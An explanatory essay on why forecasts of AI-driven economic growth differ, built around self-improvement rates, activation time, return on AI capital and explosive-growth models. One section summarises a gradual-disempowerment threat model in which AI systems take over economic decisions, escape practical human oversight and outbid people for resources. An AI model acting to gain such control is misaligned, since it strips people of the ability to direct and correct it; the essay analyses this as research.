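# How forecasts of AI-driven economic growth depend on self-improvement and the return on AI capital

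## What the forecasts predict and what they assume

Forecasts of AI-driven economic growth estimate how much artificial intelligence will add to an economy's *output*, the value of all the goods and services it produces in a year, measured as gross domestic product (GDP). US output has lately grown by about 2.4 percent a year. Nearly everyone who studies the question expects AI to raise that rate, but their estimates of the increase differ by a factor of several hundred.

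Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, written after a conference on AI, estimated that most economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while most AI insiders (people who work at the AI companies or close to them) expect it to add 3 to 30. If AI adds 1.5 points, an economy that would have grown by 2 percent grows by 3.5 percent. Compounded over ten years on top of a 2 percent baseline, an extra 0.1 points a year leaves the economy 1 percent larger than it would have been, 1.5 points leaves it 16 percent larger, and 30 points leaves it about thirteen times as large.

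Cunningham, an economist now at the AI evaluator METR, says of the spread in forecasts, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks the two camps disagree mostly about how capable AI will become, and much less about how AI affects the economy today, how fast firms adopt it, or how readily AI services can replace human ones. He points out that most academic forecasts assume AI stops improving.

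The published estimates compiled a month later in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) support his view fairly well. Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund estimate a gain of 0.2 percentage points a year for Europe. They assume that 19.9 percent of work is exposed to AI, that firms adopt it for 23 percent of that work, and that it cuts labour costs by 27 percent. Daron Acemoglu uses the same method to get 0.07 points for the United States. A forecast built this way describes the spread of the AI that existed when the inputs were chosen. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh also treat production as a collection of tasks, but they let the set of tasks that AI can do expand until it includes every task after twenty years, and growth in their model reaches about 18 percent a year. Korinek is an academic economist, so his number reflects his assumption about AI rather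 than his profession. The highest estimate comes from GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, which predicts 30 percent growth by 2035 on its default settings. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he doesn't personally expect that in the next ten years.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested Cunningham's claim directly and found evidence against it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. Each person gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy under each. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Under this scenario, the median economist still forecast growth of only 3.3 percent a year to 2030. The AI experts forecast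 3.7 percent for the same period and 5.3 percent for the late 2040s. Disagreement about which scenario would arrive accounted for 0.3 percent of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about growth *within* a scenario accounted for 16.1 percent. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

That 0.3 percent is weaker evidence against Cunningham than it looks. The economists disagreed a good deal about capabilities, with the middle half of them giving the slow scenario a probability between 17 and 60 percent. But their median forecasts were 2.0 percent growth under slow progress and 3.3 percent under rapid progress, so shifting probability from one scenario to the other barely changes the overall forecast. The same shift would matter much more for someone who expects 20 percent growth from rapid progress, but the survey included few such people.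 Karger and colleagues also concede that respondents may have pictured different AI systems under the same label. If so, disagreement about capabilities would explain more of the variance, as Cunningham argues.

Even so, his explanation is incomplete. Economists who assume AI will be better than people at most tasks and still forecast 3.3 percent growth disagree with Korinek and Suh about something besides AI. Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between "most tasks" and "all tasks", and part from the years firms need to put a capability to use. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) allows for both by dividing the dispute into three questions: which jobs AI can automate, whether institutions will slow its adoption, and whether AI can automate innovation.

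### Capital, labour and growth rates

Economists divide the inputs to production into *labour*, which is human work, and *capital*. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes capital as everything productive besides labour, such as the chair and scissors in a barber's shop. *AI capital* here means the chips, data centres, power equipment and software that train and run AI systems. Capital loses value each year as it wears out or as something better comes along. This loss, called *depreciation*, is much faster for a chip than for a warehouse.

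Everything an economy produces becomes somebody's income. If a haircut costs $50 and the barber takes home $30 in wages, the other $20 goes to whoever owns the shop and its equipment. The *capital share* of that income is 40 percent, and the labour share is the remaining 60 percent. Across rich countries, the capital share has moved between 20 and 40 percent, according to Trammell.

Forecasters also disagree about the shape of growth. The terms can be confusing, because an economy with a *falling growth rate* can still be growing. The three series below all start at 100 and grow by 10 percent in the first year.

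| Growth rate | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (10%, 9%, 8% … 1%) | 110 | 119.9 | 129.5 | 170 |
| Constant (10% every year) | 110 | 121 | 133.1 | 259 |
| Rising (10%, 11%, 12% … 19%) | 110 | 122.1 | 136.8 | 386 |

The constant case is *exponential growth*, and the rising case is *faster-than-exponential growth*. The two differ by less than 3 percent after three years, which an ordinary revision to the statistics could hide, and by half after ten. Shenk illustrates the rising case with a steeper path, in which growth is 2 percent in year one, 8 percent in year five and 25 percent in year ten.

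Writers use "explosive" loosely. Here it means output growth above 30 percent a year, whether or not the growth rate is rising. An economy that grew by 35 percent every year would be both explosive and exponential, while one whose growth rose from 2 percent to 4 percent over a century would be faster than exponential but not explosive. Some theorists reserve the word for growth so fast that the quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. No real economy could do that, so it's best to read such a result as a sign that the model omits a limit that would eventually bind.

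### Three things that "output held by AI" can mean

In a driverless taxi, the driving is a *task performed by AI*, and the part of the fare that pays for the car and its software is *value produced with AI capital*. That money goes to the company that runs the car, and so to its human shareholders. The taxi would add to the *wealth that AI agents own or control* only if the software could keep the money or decide how to spend it without any person having a real say. Predictions about AI's place in the economy often switch between these meanings. Here, *AI share* means the fraction of total output, by value, produced by AI systems and the capital they run on.

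The percentage of tasks that AI performs can be far higher than the AI share. If AI translated every document in the world for a hundredth of a cent each, it would perform every translation task but produce almost no value as measured by prices. Growth can also accelerate sharply well before AI performs nearly all tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports, from runs of GATE, that growth may pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of useful tasks. The percentage of tasks doesn't track income closely either. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but the labour share falls only from 60 to 45 percent. Surveys often use an even weaker measure, such as the share of working hours in which a person gets help from AI, which was about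 3 percent in the US in 2024 by the estimate that Karger and colleagues use.

The AI share is hard to measure because people and models often do a job together, and the result has to be divided between them. The usual method credits the person with their wages and the equipment with the rest. A high AI share therefore means a high income for the owners of AI capital, who can all be human.

According to Trammell, capital's share of income has stayed limited so far because capital has needed labour. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns less and the worker earns more. If robots and computers could do the worker's job too, extra machines would stay useful however many there were, and the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100 percent. Those owners would still be people, though perhaps rather few. About a quarter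 of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and Trammell expects ownership to grow more concentrated unless governments tax capital heavily.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines ownership by AI agents, or control without ownership. It starts from the premise that people steer the economy because they earn and spend in it. Wages make up around 60 percent of US GDP and consumer spending around 70 percent. If firms replace workers with AI, income no longer goes mainly to workers. Firms also have reason to let AI make decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers, because competitors that do so will move faster than those that wait for a manager.

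Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome *relative disempowerment*. People may grow richer in absolute terms, through capital they own or through government payments, while AI systems command a growing share of resources and make a growing share of economic decisions. GDP stays strong throughout. In the extreme case, almost all economic activity might serve AI operations that have little to do with what anyone wants. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities even though measured output is high.

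Kulveit and colleagues argue that owning the companies would not be enough for shareholders to take decisions back from AI, because the work would be too fast, too large and too complicated for people to oversee, and firms that insisted on overseeing it would lose to those that didn't. They also raise the possibility that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because software can make every choice about a fund that legally belongs to pensioners. They reason from incentives and give no date or estimate of how much AI will control. An AI share of 90 percent wouldn't show whether people still firmly direct the economy or have stopped directing it.

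### The assumptions behind a predicted AI share

Three quantities do most of the work in moving a predicted AI share up or down.

The *self-improvement rate* is the yearly rate at which AI raises the output of a given stock of AI capital by improving AI itself. For example, a data centre might do $100 million worth of work this year and $130 million worth next year, at unchanged prices, because better software is running on the same chips. If AI systems contributed a third of that improvement and human researchers the rest, the self-improvement rate is 10 percent. Published figures for software progress usually combine the two contributions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold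 a year. That figure is not a self-improvement rate, because it includes human researchers' contributions.

The *activation time* is the date when AI's own contribution starts to drive its further growth. Before then, AI advances because people keep adding money, chips and researchers. Two forecasters can agree on every rate and still make very different forecasts for 2035 because one sets the activation time at 2027 and the other at 2034.

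The *return on AI capital* is the income that each dollar of AI capital earns in a year. Suppose $100 million of servers earns $45 million in a year after electricity and staff, and loses $30 million in value because newer chips have come out. The gross return is 45 percent, and the net return, after depreciation, is 15 percent. The stock of AI capital stays constant if the owners spend the net return on other things, and grows by 15 percent without outside investment if they spend it on more servers.

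Few published models use all three under these names, but most include something that has a similar role. Task-based models, like those of the IMF team and of Korinek and colleagues, start from the tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it and the gain on each task. Korinek and Suh use an index of the most complex task that AI can do, and GATE ties automation to the amount of computation available. Other models, including those of Cunningham and colleagues and of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, describe research itself. Their central quantity is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 percent change in another. Here, it measures how much faster new improvements arrive when AI's algorithms are 1 percent better. With human labour and other outside inputs held fixed, the growth rate of algorithmic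 efficiency (the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given capability) rises if the elasticity is above 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1, and falls if it is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the rising case *self-sustaining acceleration*. Finally, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, works backwards from big technology firms' spending.

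| Kind of model | Nearest to the self-improvement rate | Nearest to the activation time | Nearest to the return on AI capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-based (Korinek and colleagues) | Yearly rise in tasks affected and in the gain per task, which the forecaster chooses | The path of adoption | The rental rate of capital |
| Full automation (Korinek and Suh) | Growth of the automation index | The date when labour stops being scarce | What one more unit of capital adds to output |
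| Computation-based (Epoch AI's GATE) | The fall in the computation that training needs | No set date; it depends on investment | The payoff that justifies buying more computation |
| Research feedback (Cunningham and colleagues; Davidson and colleagues) | The elasticity of new improvements | The date when that elasticity passes one | The extra output that finances more research and chips |
| Investment-based (Wachter and Wachter) | A jump in AI-sector productivity, by a factor of about 2.7 | A two-year window with a 50 percent chance of a jump each year | The profits that firms need to justify their spending |

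These quantities play the same role but have different units. An elasticity of 0.8, for instance, is not an annual rate. Converting it into a self-improvement rate requires other numbers, such as how fast AI is already improving and how much of the research AI does, and two people who agree on the 0.8 can easily disagree about those.

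## How the predicted AI share moves with each assumption

A small model is enough to compare how much the self-improvement rate, the activation time and the return on AI capital affect the predicted AI share. It divides the economy into the output that AI capital produces and everything else. The model uses round numbers for illustration, and its results are not forecasts.

### A two-part economy

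Let X be the ratio of AI output to other output. If AI capital produces $3 for every $100 that the rest of the economy produces, X is 0.03 and the AI share, X/(1 + X), is 2.9 percent. From the activation time T onwards, the ratio grows at a constant rate D, the *growth advantage* of AI output over other output:

X = X₀ × exp(D × (t − T))

Here X₀ is the ratio at activation, t is the date in years, and exp is the exponential function, which compounds growth continuously. A growth advantage of 0.23 multiplies the ratio by 1.26 over a full year. Before T, the model simply holds X at X₀. The growth advantage has four components:

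D = reinvested income − depreciation + self-improvement − growth elsewhere

In the base case, $100 of servers earns $40 in a year after running costs. The owners spend all of it on more servers, while the old ones lose $25 of their value, so AI capital grows at a rate of 0.15. Self-improvement raises the output of each server at a rate of 0.10, so AI output grows at 0.25. The rest of the economy grows at 0.02, so D, the difference between the two growth rates, is 0.23. Company accounts would be needed to check whether real AI capital nets 15 percent a year. The model also holds relative prices fixed, although AI output would probably get cheaper as it became plentiful.

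Starting from X₀ = 0.03, and counting years from the base-case activation time, the results are:

| Assumption | D | AI share after 10 years | AI share after 20 years | Years until AI produces half of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.23 | 23% | 75% | 15.2 |
| Self-improvement of 0 | 0.13 | 10% | 29% | 27.0 |
| Self-improvement of 0.20 | 0.33 | 45% | 96% | 10.6 |
| Gross return of 0.50 | 0.33 | 45% | 96% | 10.6 |
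| Owners reinvest 80% of income | 0.15 | 12% | 38% | 23.4 |
| Activation three years later | 0.23 | 13% | 60% | 18.2 |

The predicted AI share depends heavily on how much owners reinvest. Owners who reinvest 80 percent of their $40 buy $32 of new servers, but $25 of that replaces worn-out ones, so the stock grows by $7 a year instead of the $15 it would grow with full reinvestment. If they reinvest 62.5 percent, the stock stops growing, and only self-improvement raises AI output. Below 42.5 percent, AI output grows more slowly than the rest of the economy, so the AI share shrinks.

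The ratio X can grow without limit, but the share can't pass 100 percent, so it follows an S-shaped *logistic* curve. It rises slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point, and slowly again near the end. In the base case, the share gains 0.7 percentage points in its first year. A straight line at that pace would reach half of output after 65 years, while the curve gets there in 15. Nordhaus (2017) drew such a line in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* for the share of US income going to all capital. That share was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, and he calculated that it would reach 80 percent, the level at which growth takes off in his model, around 2100. He called this kind of projection primitive. If a small AI sector is compounding within total capital, a straight line will put the date much too late.

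Logistic curves have described the replacement of one technology by another fairly well. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978) explains why, using nearly the same accounting as the two-part model. A producer expands by reinvesting profit, and the profit on each unit is the market price minus the cost. Two producers selling the same thing face the same price, so subtracting one growth equation from the other removes it. The logarithm of the ratio of the cheaper producer's market share to the other's then rises in a straight line. Its yearly increase is the difference in their costs divided by the capital needed for one more unit of yearly capacity. If steel from the old process costs $100 a ton, steel from the new one costs $90, and capacity for another ton a year costs $50, the slope is 0.20. This slope corresponds to D. The derivation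 applies only once a new technology pays for its own growth, since a technology starting from zero needs outside money. The date when it becomes self-funding therefore resembles the activation time, except that the requirement here is financial.

Peterka and Fleck reproduce Fisher and Pry's list of 17 substitutions, with the time that each took, or was on course to take, to go from 10 to 90 percent of its market. The times run from 8 years for detergent replacing soap in Japan to 58 years for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber. At the base-case growth advantage, AI would go from 10 to 90 percent of the whole economy in 19 years, about as fast as organic insecticides replaced inorganic ones. That seems quick, given how much larger the economy is than the insecticide market. Projections from the early part of a curve can also be wrong. The list gives 1981, three years after Peterka and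 Fleck wrote, as the halfway point for plastic replacing metal in cars, but cars are still mostly metal.

In the base case, the growth rate of the whole economy rises from 2.7 percent a year at activation to 7.6 percent in year ten and 21 percent in year twenty, and approaches 28 percent in the long run. It rises because AI output grows faster than the rest of the economy and so makes up more and more of the total, even though neither part's own growth rate increases. A rising national growth rate would therefore be weak evidence that AI output itself was growing faster than exponentially.

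*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) applies this idea to two million years of estimated world output. It fits the record with a sum of exponentials, one for each way of making a living, such as hunting, farming and industry. In such a model, a new source of growth may exist on a small scale long before it noticeably affects total output.

### Errors in rates and errors in dates

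Taking logarithms turns the formula for X into a sum, ln X = ln X₀ + D(t − T). If the estimate of D is off by a small amount dD, and the estimate of T by dT, the error in ln X is:

(t − T) × dD − D × dT

The horizon, t − T, multiplies any error in the rate D, so the effect on ln X grows every year. An error in the activation time T changes ln X by the same amount at every horizon, because it only shifts the curve left or right. If a forecaster sets D too high by 0.05, her predicted ratio is 1.3 times the correct value after five years and 2.7 times after twenty. If she instead sets T two years too early, her ratio is 1.6 times the correct value in both years.

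The error in the AI share S equals the error in ln X times S(1 − S), a factor that is largest when AI produces half of output. Ten years into the base case, this factor is 0.18, so an extra percentage point of growth advantage adds about 1.8 percentage points to the share, and a one-year delay lowers it by about 4.

This gives a rough way to tell which disagreements are worth settling first. Suppose two people disagree by seven years about the activation time and by 0.10 about the self-improvement rate. With a growth advantage of 0.23, the timing disagreement contributes 1.6 to the gap between their values of ln X, and the rate disagreement contributes 0.10 for each year of the horizon. The timing disagreement therefore matters more until the horizon reaches about sixteen years. For a forecast of 2035, the activation time deserves at least as much attention as the self-improvement rate, though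 much of the argument about AI and growth is about the rate.

An error in the starting ratio, X₀, shifts the whole base-case curve in time. Halving X₀ to 0.015 delays the curve by three years, and dividing it by ten delays it by ten years. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) has a similar result. In its model, AI improves exponentially while people design it, then much faster once it is good enough to take over the design work. Kendiukhov measures AI by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, and assumes as an example that human intelligence starts at 100 times the level of AI. AI then takes over the design work after ten years. If the starting gap were ten times larger or smaller, that date would move by less than five years. Processor performance is a crude measure of intelligence, but the arithmetic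 doesn't depend on it. The starting point matters little when growth is fast and exponential, provided the growth rate is right and holds.

The formula can also be used backwards, to find the growth advantage (D) that someone else's forecast requires. Axios reports in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that AI does nearly a third of the economy's work in the extreme scenario, in which labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. The 15 points of income that labour loses are a closer guide to the value of AI's output than its share of work. If all 15 points went to the owners of AI capital, the AI share would rise from 3 to 18 percent in about four years, which requires a D of about 0.50, twice the base case. That may be too high, because some of the 15 points might go to owners of other capital. If AI's third of the work were also a third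 of output by value, its share would have to grow elevenfold, and D would be 0.70.

### What the path of the AI share leaves open

If statisticians measured the AI share perfectly every year, they could calculate ln X and get D from its slope. Since growth elsewhere is easy to observe, they could then work out that AI output was growing at 0.25, but they couldn't tell why. In the table, for example, setting the self-improvement rate to 0.20 produces the same share in every year as setting the gross return to 0.50.

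Economists call this an *identification problem* because the data are consistent with more than one set of causes. For example, AI output could grow at 0.25 in two economies for different reasons. In the first, the base case, capital grows at 0.15 and self-improvement adds 0.10. In the second, AI capital earns a gross return of 50 percent, the owners reinvest all of it, and AI doesn't improve itself. After ten years the AI share is 23 percent in both. But the first economy has 4.5 times as much AI capital as it started with, while the second has 12 times as much, along with the buildings and electricity needed to run it. If the supply of new chips then fell to just enough to replace old ones, AI output would keep growing at 0.10 in the first economy and stop growing in the second.

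Measuring the capital would separate these two cases, but it wouldn't show whether AI had raised output per server. That output can also rise because human researchers improved the software or because the newest chips are better in ways the price index doesn't reflect.

The activation time has its own identification problem. A curve that starts from a ratio of 0.03 in 2027 is identical, from 2029 onwards, to one that starts from 0.0475 in 2029. To tell them apart, one would have to see a bend in the data where AI's own contribution took over. There would be no bend if outside investors had already been increasing AI output by 25 percent a year.

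The same difficulty arises in published models. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) compares an economy in which the AI industry uses its own products to make more AI with one in which it doesn't. Firms start adopting AI when its productivity passes one threshold, and by a second threshold AI has replaced all the labour it can in making final goods. Between these thresholds, wages, prices and output at any given level of AI productivity are the same in both economies. After the second threshold, an AI industry that uses its own products continues to replace labour with AI, and both growth and inequality keep rising. A government relying on economic statistics therefore couldn't tell which economy it was in until the other industries had finished adopting AI.

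Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a growth rate close to the base case, but from different sources of growth. They expect that once AI can do all essential work, output growth could rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. AI output in the base case grows by 28 percent over a full year. Their range is based on general-purpose computers and robots and explicitly excludes the faster progress in the algorithms of leading AI models, whereas self-improvement accounts for two-fifths of growth in the base case. Because the breakdowns differ this much, the similar totals are not evidence for either one.

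The problem can extend even to two million years of data, which barely distinguish two formulas that Hanson fitted to them. One simply adds old and new ways of growing together. The other lets them help or replace each other, so that a transition can be gradual or abrupt. Both have the same number of adjustable parameters, and their average errors are 1.8 percent for the simple sum and 1.7 percent for the other formula. Yet in the simple sum the industrial economy doubles every 15 years and has dominated since 1903, while in the other formula it doubles every 6.3 years and begins to dominate only in 2020.

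### Reinvesting the gains from self-improvement

The base case assumes that owners reinvest the same dollar amount from each server every year, even as its income grows. Self-improvement makes each server produce more every year, so at fixed prices it also earns more. A server that earns $40 for every $100 of its cost at activation earns $109 by year ten. Its owners still reinvest only $40 and spend the other $69 elsewhere, so the share of income they reinvest falls from 100 percent in the first year to 37 percent in year ten.

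With full reinvestment, AI capital grows at a rate of 0.40 × exp(0.10t) − 0.25, where t now counts years from activation. The rate is 0.15 at first, 0.41 after five years and 0.84 after ten. Self-improvement still adds a constant 0.10. Growth is now faster than exponential, and the AI share after ten years is 84 percent instead of 23. AI produces half of output after eight years, and economic growth passes 30 percent a year at about the same time.

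*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) contains the closest published match to this structure. In its simplest case, output is AK + BL, where K is the capital stock, A is what a unit of capital produces, L is labour and B is what a unit of labour produces. If AI capital is the only capital, AK is AI output and BL is all other output. Output can be consumed or turned into new machines, so A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. In the base case, A starts at 0.4. Capital grows at a rate equal to the fraction of output saved times A, minus depreciation. If A stays fixed, growth is exponential and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If A rises, growth is faster than exponential and labour's share falls sooner.

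In the long run, Nordhaus's model follows the same equation, with growth equal to the rate of improvement, plus saving times an exponentially rising return, minus depreciation. The result surprised him enough that he checked it with a simulation. With capital improving by 10 percent a year, as in the two-part model, growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. One reason this takes so much longer than in the two-part model is that he sets the *elasticity of substitution* between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 1.25. Machines can replace people in his economy, but not easily, so scarce labour holds growth back for decades. In the two-part model, a dollar of AI output is as good as a dollar of any other output from the start.

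The growth rate in this model never becomes infinite, so the 84 percent is not the product of a mathematical singularity. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish a *Type I* explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date, from a *Type II* explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a definite date. Their example of Type I is an economy that automates the production of all goods from some date onwards while technology keeps improving at a steady rate. The reinvested case is also Type I. It doesn't need self-sustaining acceleration as Cunningham and colleagues define it, because the self-improvement rate stays at 0.10 however good AI has become. All the acceleration comes from reinvesting the returns on capital in more capital, on terms that improve over time.

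Trammell and Korinek give a theoretical reason to expect owners to reinvest a good part of the gains. When the return on capital rises, a dollar saved today buys more consumption later. They show that if A keeps growing at a constant rate, saving can't fall fast enough to stop faster-than-exponential growth, unless people become ever less willing to put off consumption as they get richer. On that argument, the base case is the odd one, because it requires owners to reinvest a shrinking fraction of their income even as the return on it rises sharply.

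But full reinvestment is also an odd assumption. In an economy with $30 trillion of other output, the model starts with $2.25 trillion of AI capital. After ten years, it has $10 trillion in the base case and about $178 trillion with full reinvestment. AI capital then produces 84 percent of all output, and everything it produces goes into building more AI capital, so people consume nothing that AI makes. Power stations and chip factories would also have to expand about eightyfold in ten years. For this sort of reason, *GATE* (2025), the Epoch AI model, includes costs of adjusting the capital stock. Users can vary these costs and how strongly AI and human inputs complement each other.

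Intermediate assumptions about reinvestment give intermediate AI shares, but growth eventually becomes faster than exponential if owners reinvest any constant fraction of their income, including the gains from self-improvement. If they reinvest 80 percent, the AI share after ten years is 57 percent. If they reinvest half, AI capital shrinks at first and the ten-year share is only 15 percent, well below the base case, but the growth rate is still rising.

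Growth can also be slower than exponential. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) makes the income from capital depend on K raised to some power, then subtracts depreciation and the cost of deploying AI. As the capital stock grows, each dollar of capital earns the same amount if the power is 1, more if it is above 1, and less if it is below 1. With a power above 1, capital can become infinite in finite time if it starts high enough. With a power of 0.8 in the two-part model, and the gains from self-improvement paid out as in the base case, the gross return falls from 40 to 32 percent over the decade and the AI share reaches only 13 percent.

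| Years after activation | Return falls as AI capital grows | Base case: gains paid out | Gains fully reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 8.7% | 14.7% |
| 8 | 10.5% | 15.9% | 50.9% |
| 10 | 13.5% | 23.0% | 84.1% |

All three columns use the same self-improvement rate, depreciation, starting ratio and initial return. They differ only in what happens to income as AI capital grows and improves, and after two years they are less than a percentage point apart. The middle column shows exponential growth, which requires that the return on each dollar not fall as capital accumulates and that owners hold reinvestment per dollar steady while their income per dollar rises. Anyone who fits an exponential curve to a few years of data and extends it to 2035 assumes both. Kendiukhov makes the same point about his own model, in which the trend before AI takes over its own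 design is compatible with any law of growth afterwards. He adds that the change might be gradual, in which case some acceleration should show up early.

Exponential growth can also return when production needs an input in fixed supply. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which AI can replace all labour, but land or some other fixed input earns a constant 5 percent of income. Capital then has diminishing returns, so with steady technological progress the economy settles at a constant growth rate instead of growing faster than exponentially. That rate is twenty times the rate of technological progress. Progress of 1 percent a year, slower than rich countries have managed for most of the past century, would sustain growth of 20 percent a year.

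## The case for rapid growth: AI labour can be bought and multiplied

Investment can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine has added less to output than the last. The case for rapid growth is that AI would remove this limit. If an AI system can do a person's job, the income from its work can buy more AI workers, whose output can fund still more. This doesn't require the AI to improve itself, and in the two-part model, AI output grows even when the self-improvement rate is zero.

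Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the fullest case for this view in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They take seriously the objection that electricity, cars and computers changed daily life while income per person in rich countries kept growing at about 2 percent a year, and they accept it for most future technologies, including fusion power. They make an exception for AI because labour is the most important input to production and the only major one that investment can't increase. Investment could already increase the supply of computers and other capital, but AI workers would let it increase the supply of labour too. Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion in 2001 with a model in which growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, about 40 percent.

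### How cheap AI workers have to be

The simplest model that Erdil and Besiroglu use has no technological progress at all. Output, Y, depends on the number of workers, L, whether human or AI, and on other capital, K:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

One percent more workers raises output by 0.7 percent, and one percent more capital raises it by 0.3 percent. The constant A comes from US figures for 2019: $20 trillion of output, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. Each year the economy saves a fraction s of its output. A fraction f of those savings buys AI workers at c dollars each, and the rest buys other capital:

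new AI workers = s × f × Y / c

new capital = s × (1 − f) × Y

AI workers eventually outnumber people, so the human workforce drops out of the calculation. In the long run AI workers and capital grow at the same rate, and growth is fastest when f is 0.7, the same as labour's exponent. Before depreciation, the growth rate is then:

g = 1,262 × s / c^0.7

Doubling the saving rate doubles growth, and halving the cost of an AI worker multiplies growth by about 1.6. For the economy to grow 30 percent a year, an AI worker can cost at most $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. That limit is about $15,000 if the economy saves 20 percent of its output and about $40,000 if it saves 40 percent.

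To estimate the actual cost, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that AI software is as efficient as the human brain. Joseph Carlsmith's best guess is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At 2023 chip prices, hardware that fast costs about $15,000 per AI worker. Western countries have often saved 20 percent of output, so the estimate falls almost exactly on the threshold, and a small change in any input moves growth well above or below 30 percent.

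| Cost of an AI worker | Saving 20%, no depreciation | Saving 40%, no depreciation | Saving 20%, depreciation 30% | Saving 40%, depreciation 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 151% | 302% | 121% | 272% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| $150,000 | 6% | 12% | below zero | below zero |

The bottom row uses an estimate of the brain's computation that is ten times the best guess. "Below zero" means AI workers would wear out faster than savings could replace them, so growth would still depend on people. The top row shouldn't be taken literally either, because with workers that cheap, something missing from the formula would limit growth, such as how fast anyone can build chip factories.

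Depreciation matters more than the main calculation suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu treat it as negligible, and add in a footnote that an economy losing 30 percent of its capital a year could still reach explosive growth by saving 40 percent of its output, as some East Asian countries have. But they also assume in their chip prices that a chip runs for three years, which implies that about a third of the stock wears out each year. *GATE* uses default depreciation rates of 30 percent for computing hardware and 6.5 percent for other capital. With those rates and $15,000 workers, an economy that saves 20 percent of its output grows by about 9.5 percent a year, and would have to save about 34 percent to grow by 30 percent.

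Erdil and Besiroglu describe c both as the cost of building an AI worker and as the cost of running one, but in the equation it should be the price of adding one worker to the stock. In their example, a $30,000 chip does the work of 1.6 people and uses $30,000 of electricity over three years. Each worker costs $18,750 in hardware, or $37,500 with electricity. At a saving rate of 20 percent and before depreciation, growth is 26 percent if c covers only hardware and 16 percent if it also includes electricity.

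With these corrections, the calculation doesn't establish 30 percent growth at 2023 prices. The corrections matter less if AI that can do most jobs arrives later, because the price of a given amount of computation has been halving about every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years, which would outweigh both corrections. Better software could lower the cost further, and a company can copy its most capable AI worker as often as it likes. But the estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies. Industrial robots cost around $100,000 each when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, and the two couldn't predict how far mass production would lower that price. Heavy demand would also raise the price of chips.

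Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. This capacity had doubled roughly every ten months over the previous six years. At that pace, the number of virtual workers it could run would match the world's labour force of 3.6 billion in about seven years.

### Delays, customers and governments

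Because savings take time to turn into AI workers, Erdil and Besiroglu test a version of the model in which investment catches up with saving gradually. If growth would be 30 percent without a delay, an average lag of two years reduces it to 21 percent, and a lag of five years to 16 percent. They consider this effect minor next to the other uncertainties. That's fair if AI workers are very cheap, but not if growth without the delay would be close to the 30 percent threshold.

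They cite China as a precedent for building so much so fast. Its economy sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and briefly reached about 15. They argue that doubling the higher figure isn't far-fetched when AI can help with the construction. But China was catching up and could buy equipment that other countries had already designed and learned to make, while a world economy growing by 30 percent a year would have no other economy to buy from.

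A less familiar objection is that there may not be enough demand for all this output. Doubling the human population could double output by giving twice as many people the same things. AI workers aren't consumers, so the extra goods would have to go to existing people, who may not want ever more of what they have. Erdil and Besiroglu partly concede this, and expect explosive growth to be much harder if AI can't also speed up research. But they point out that raising everyone in a typical country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply its GDP many times over without any new technology.

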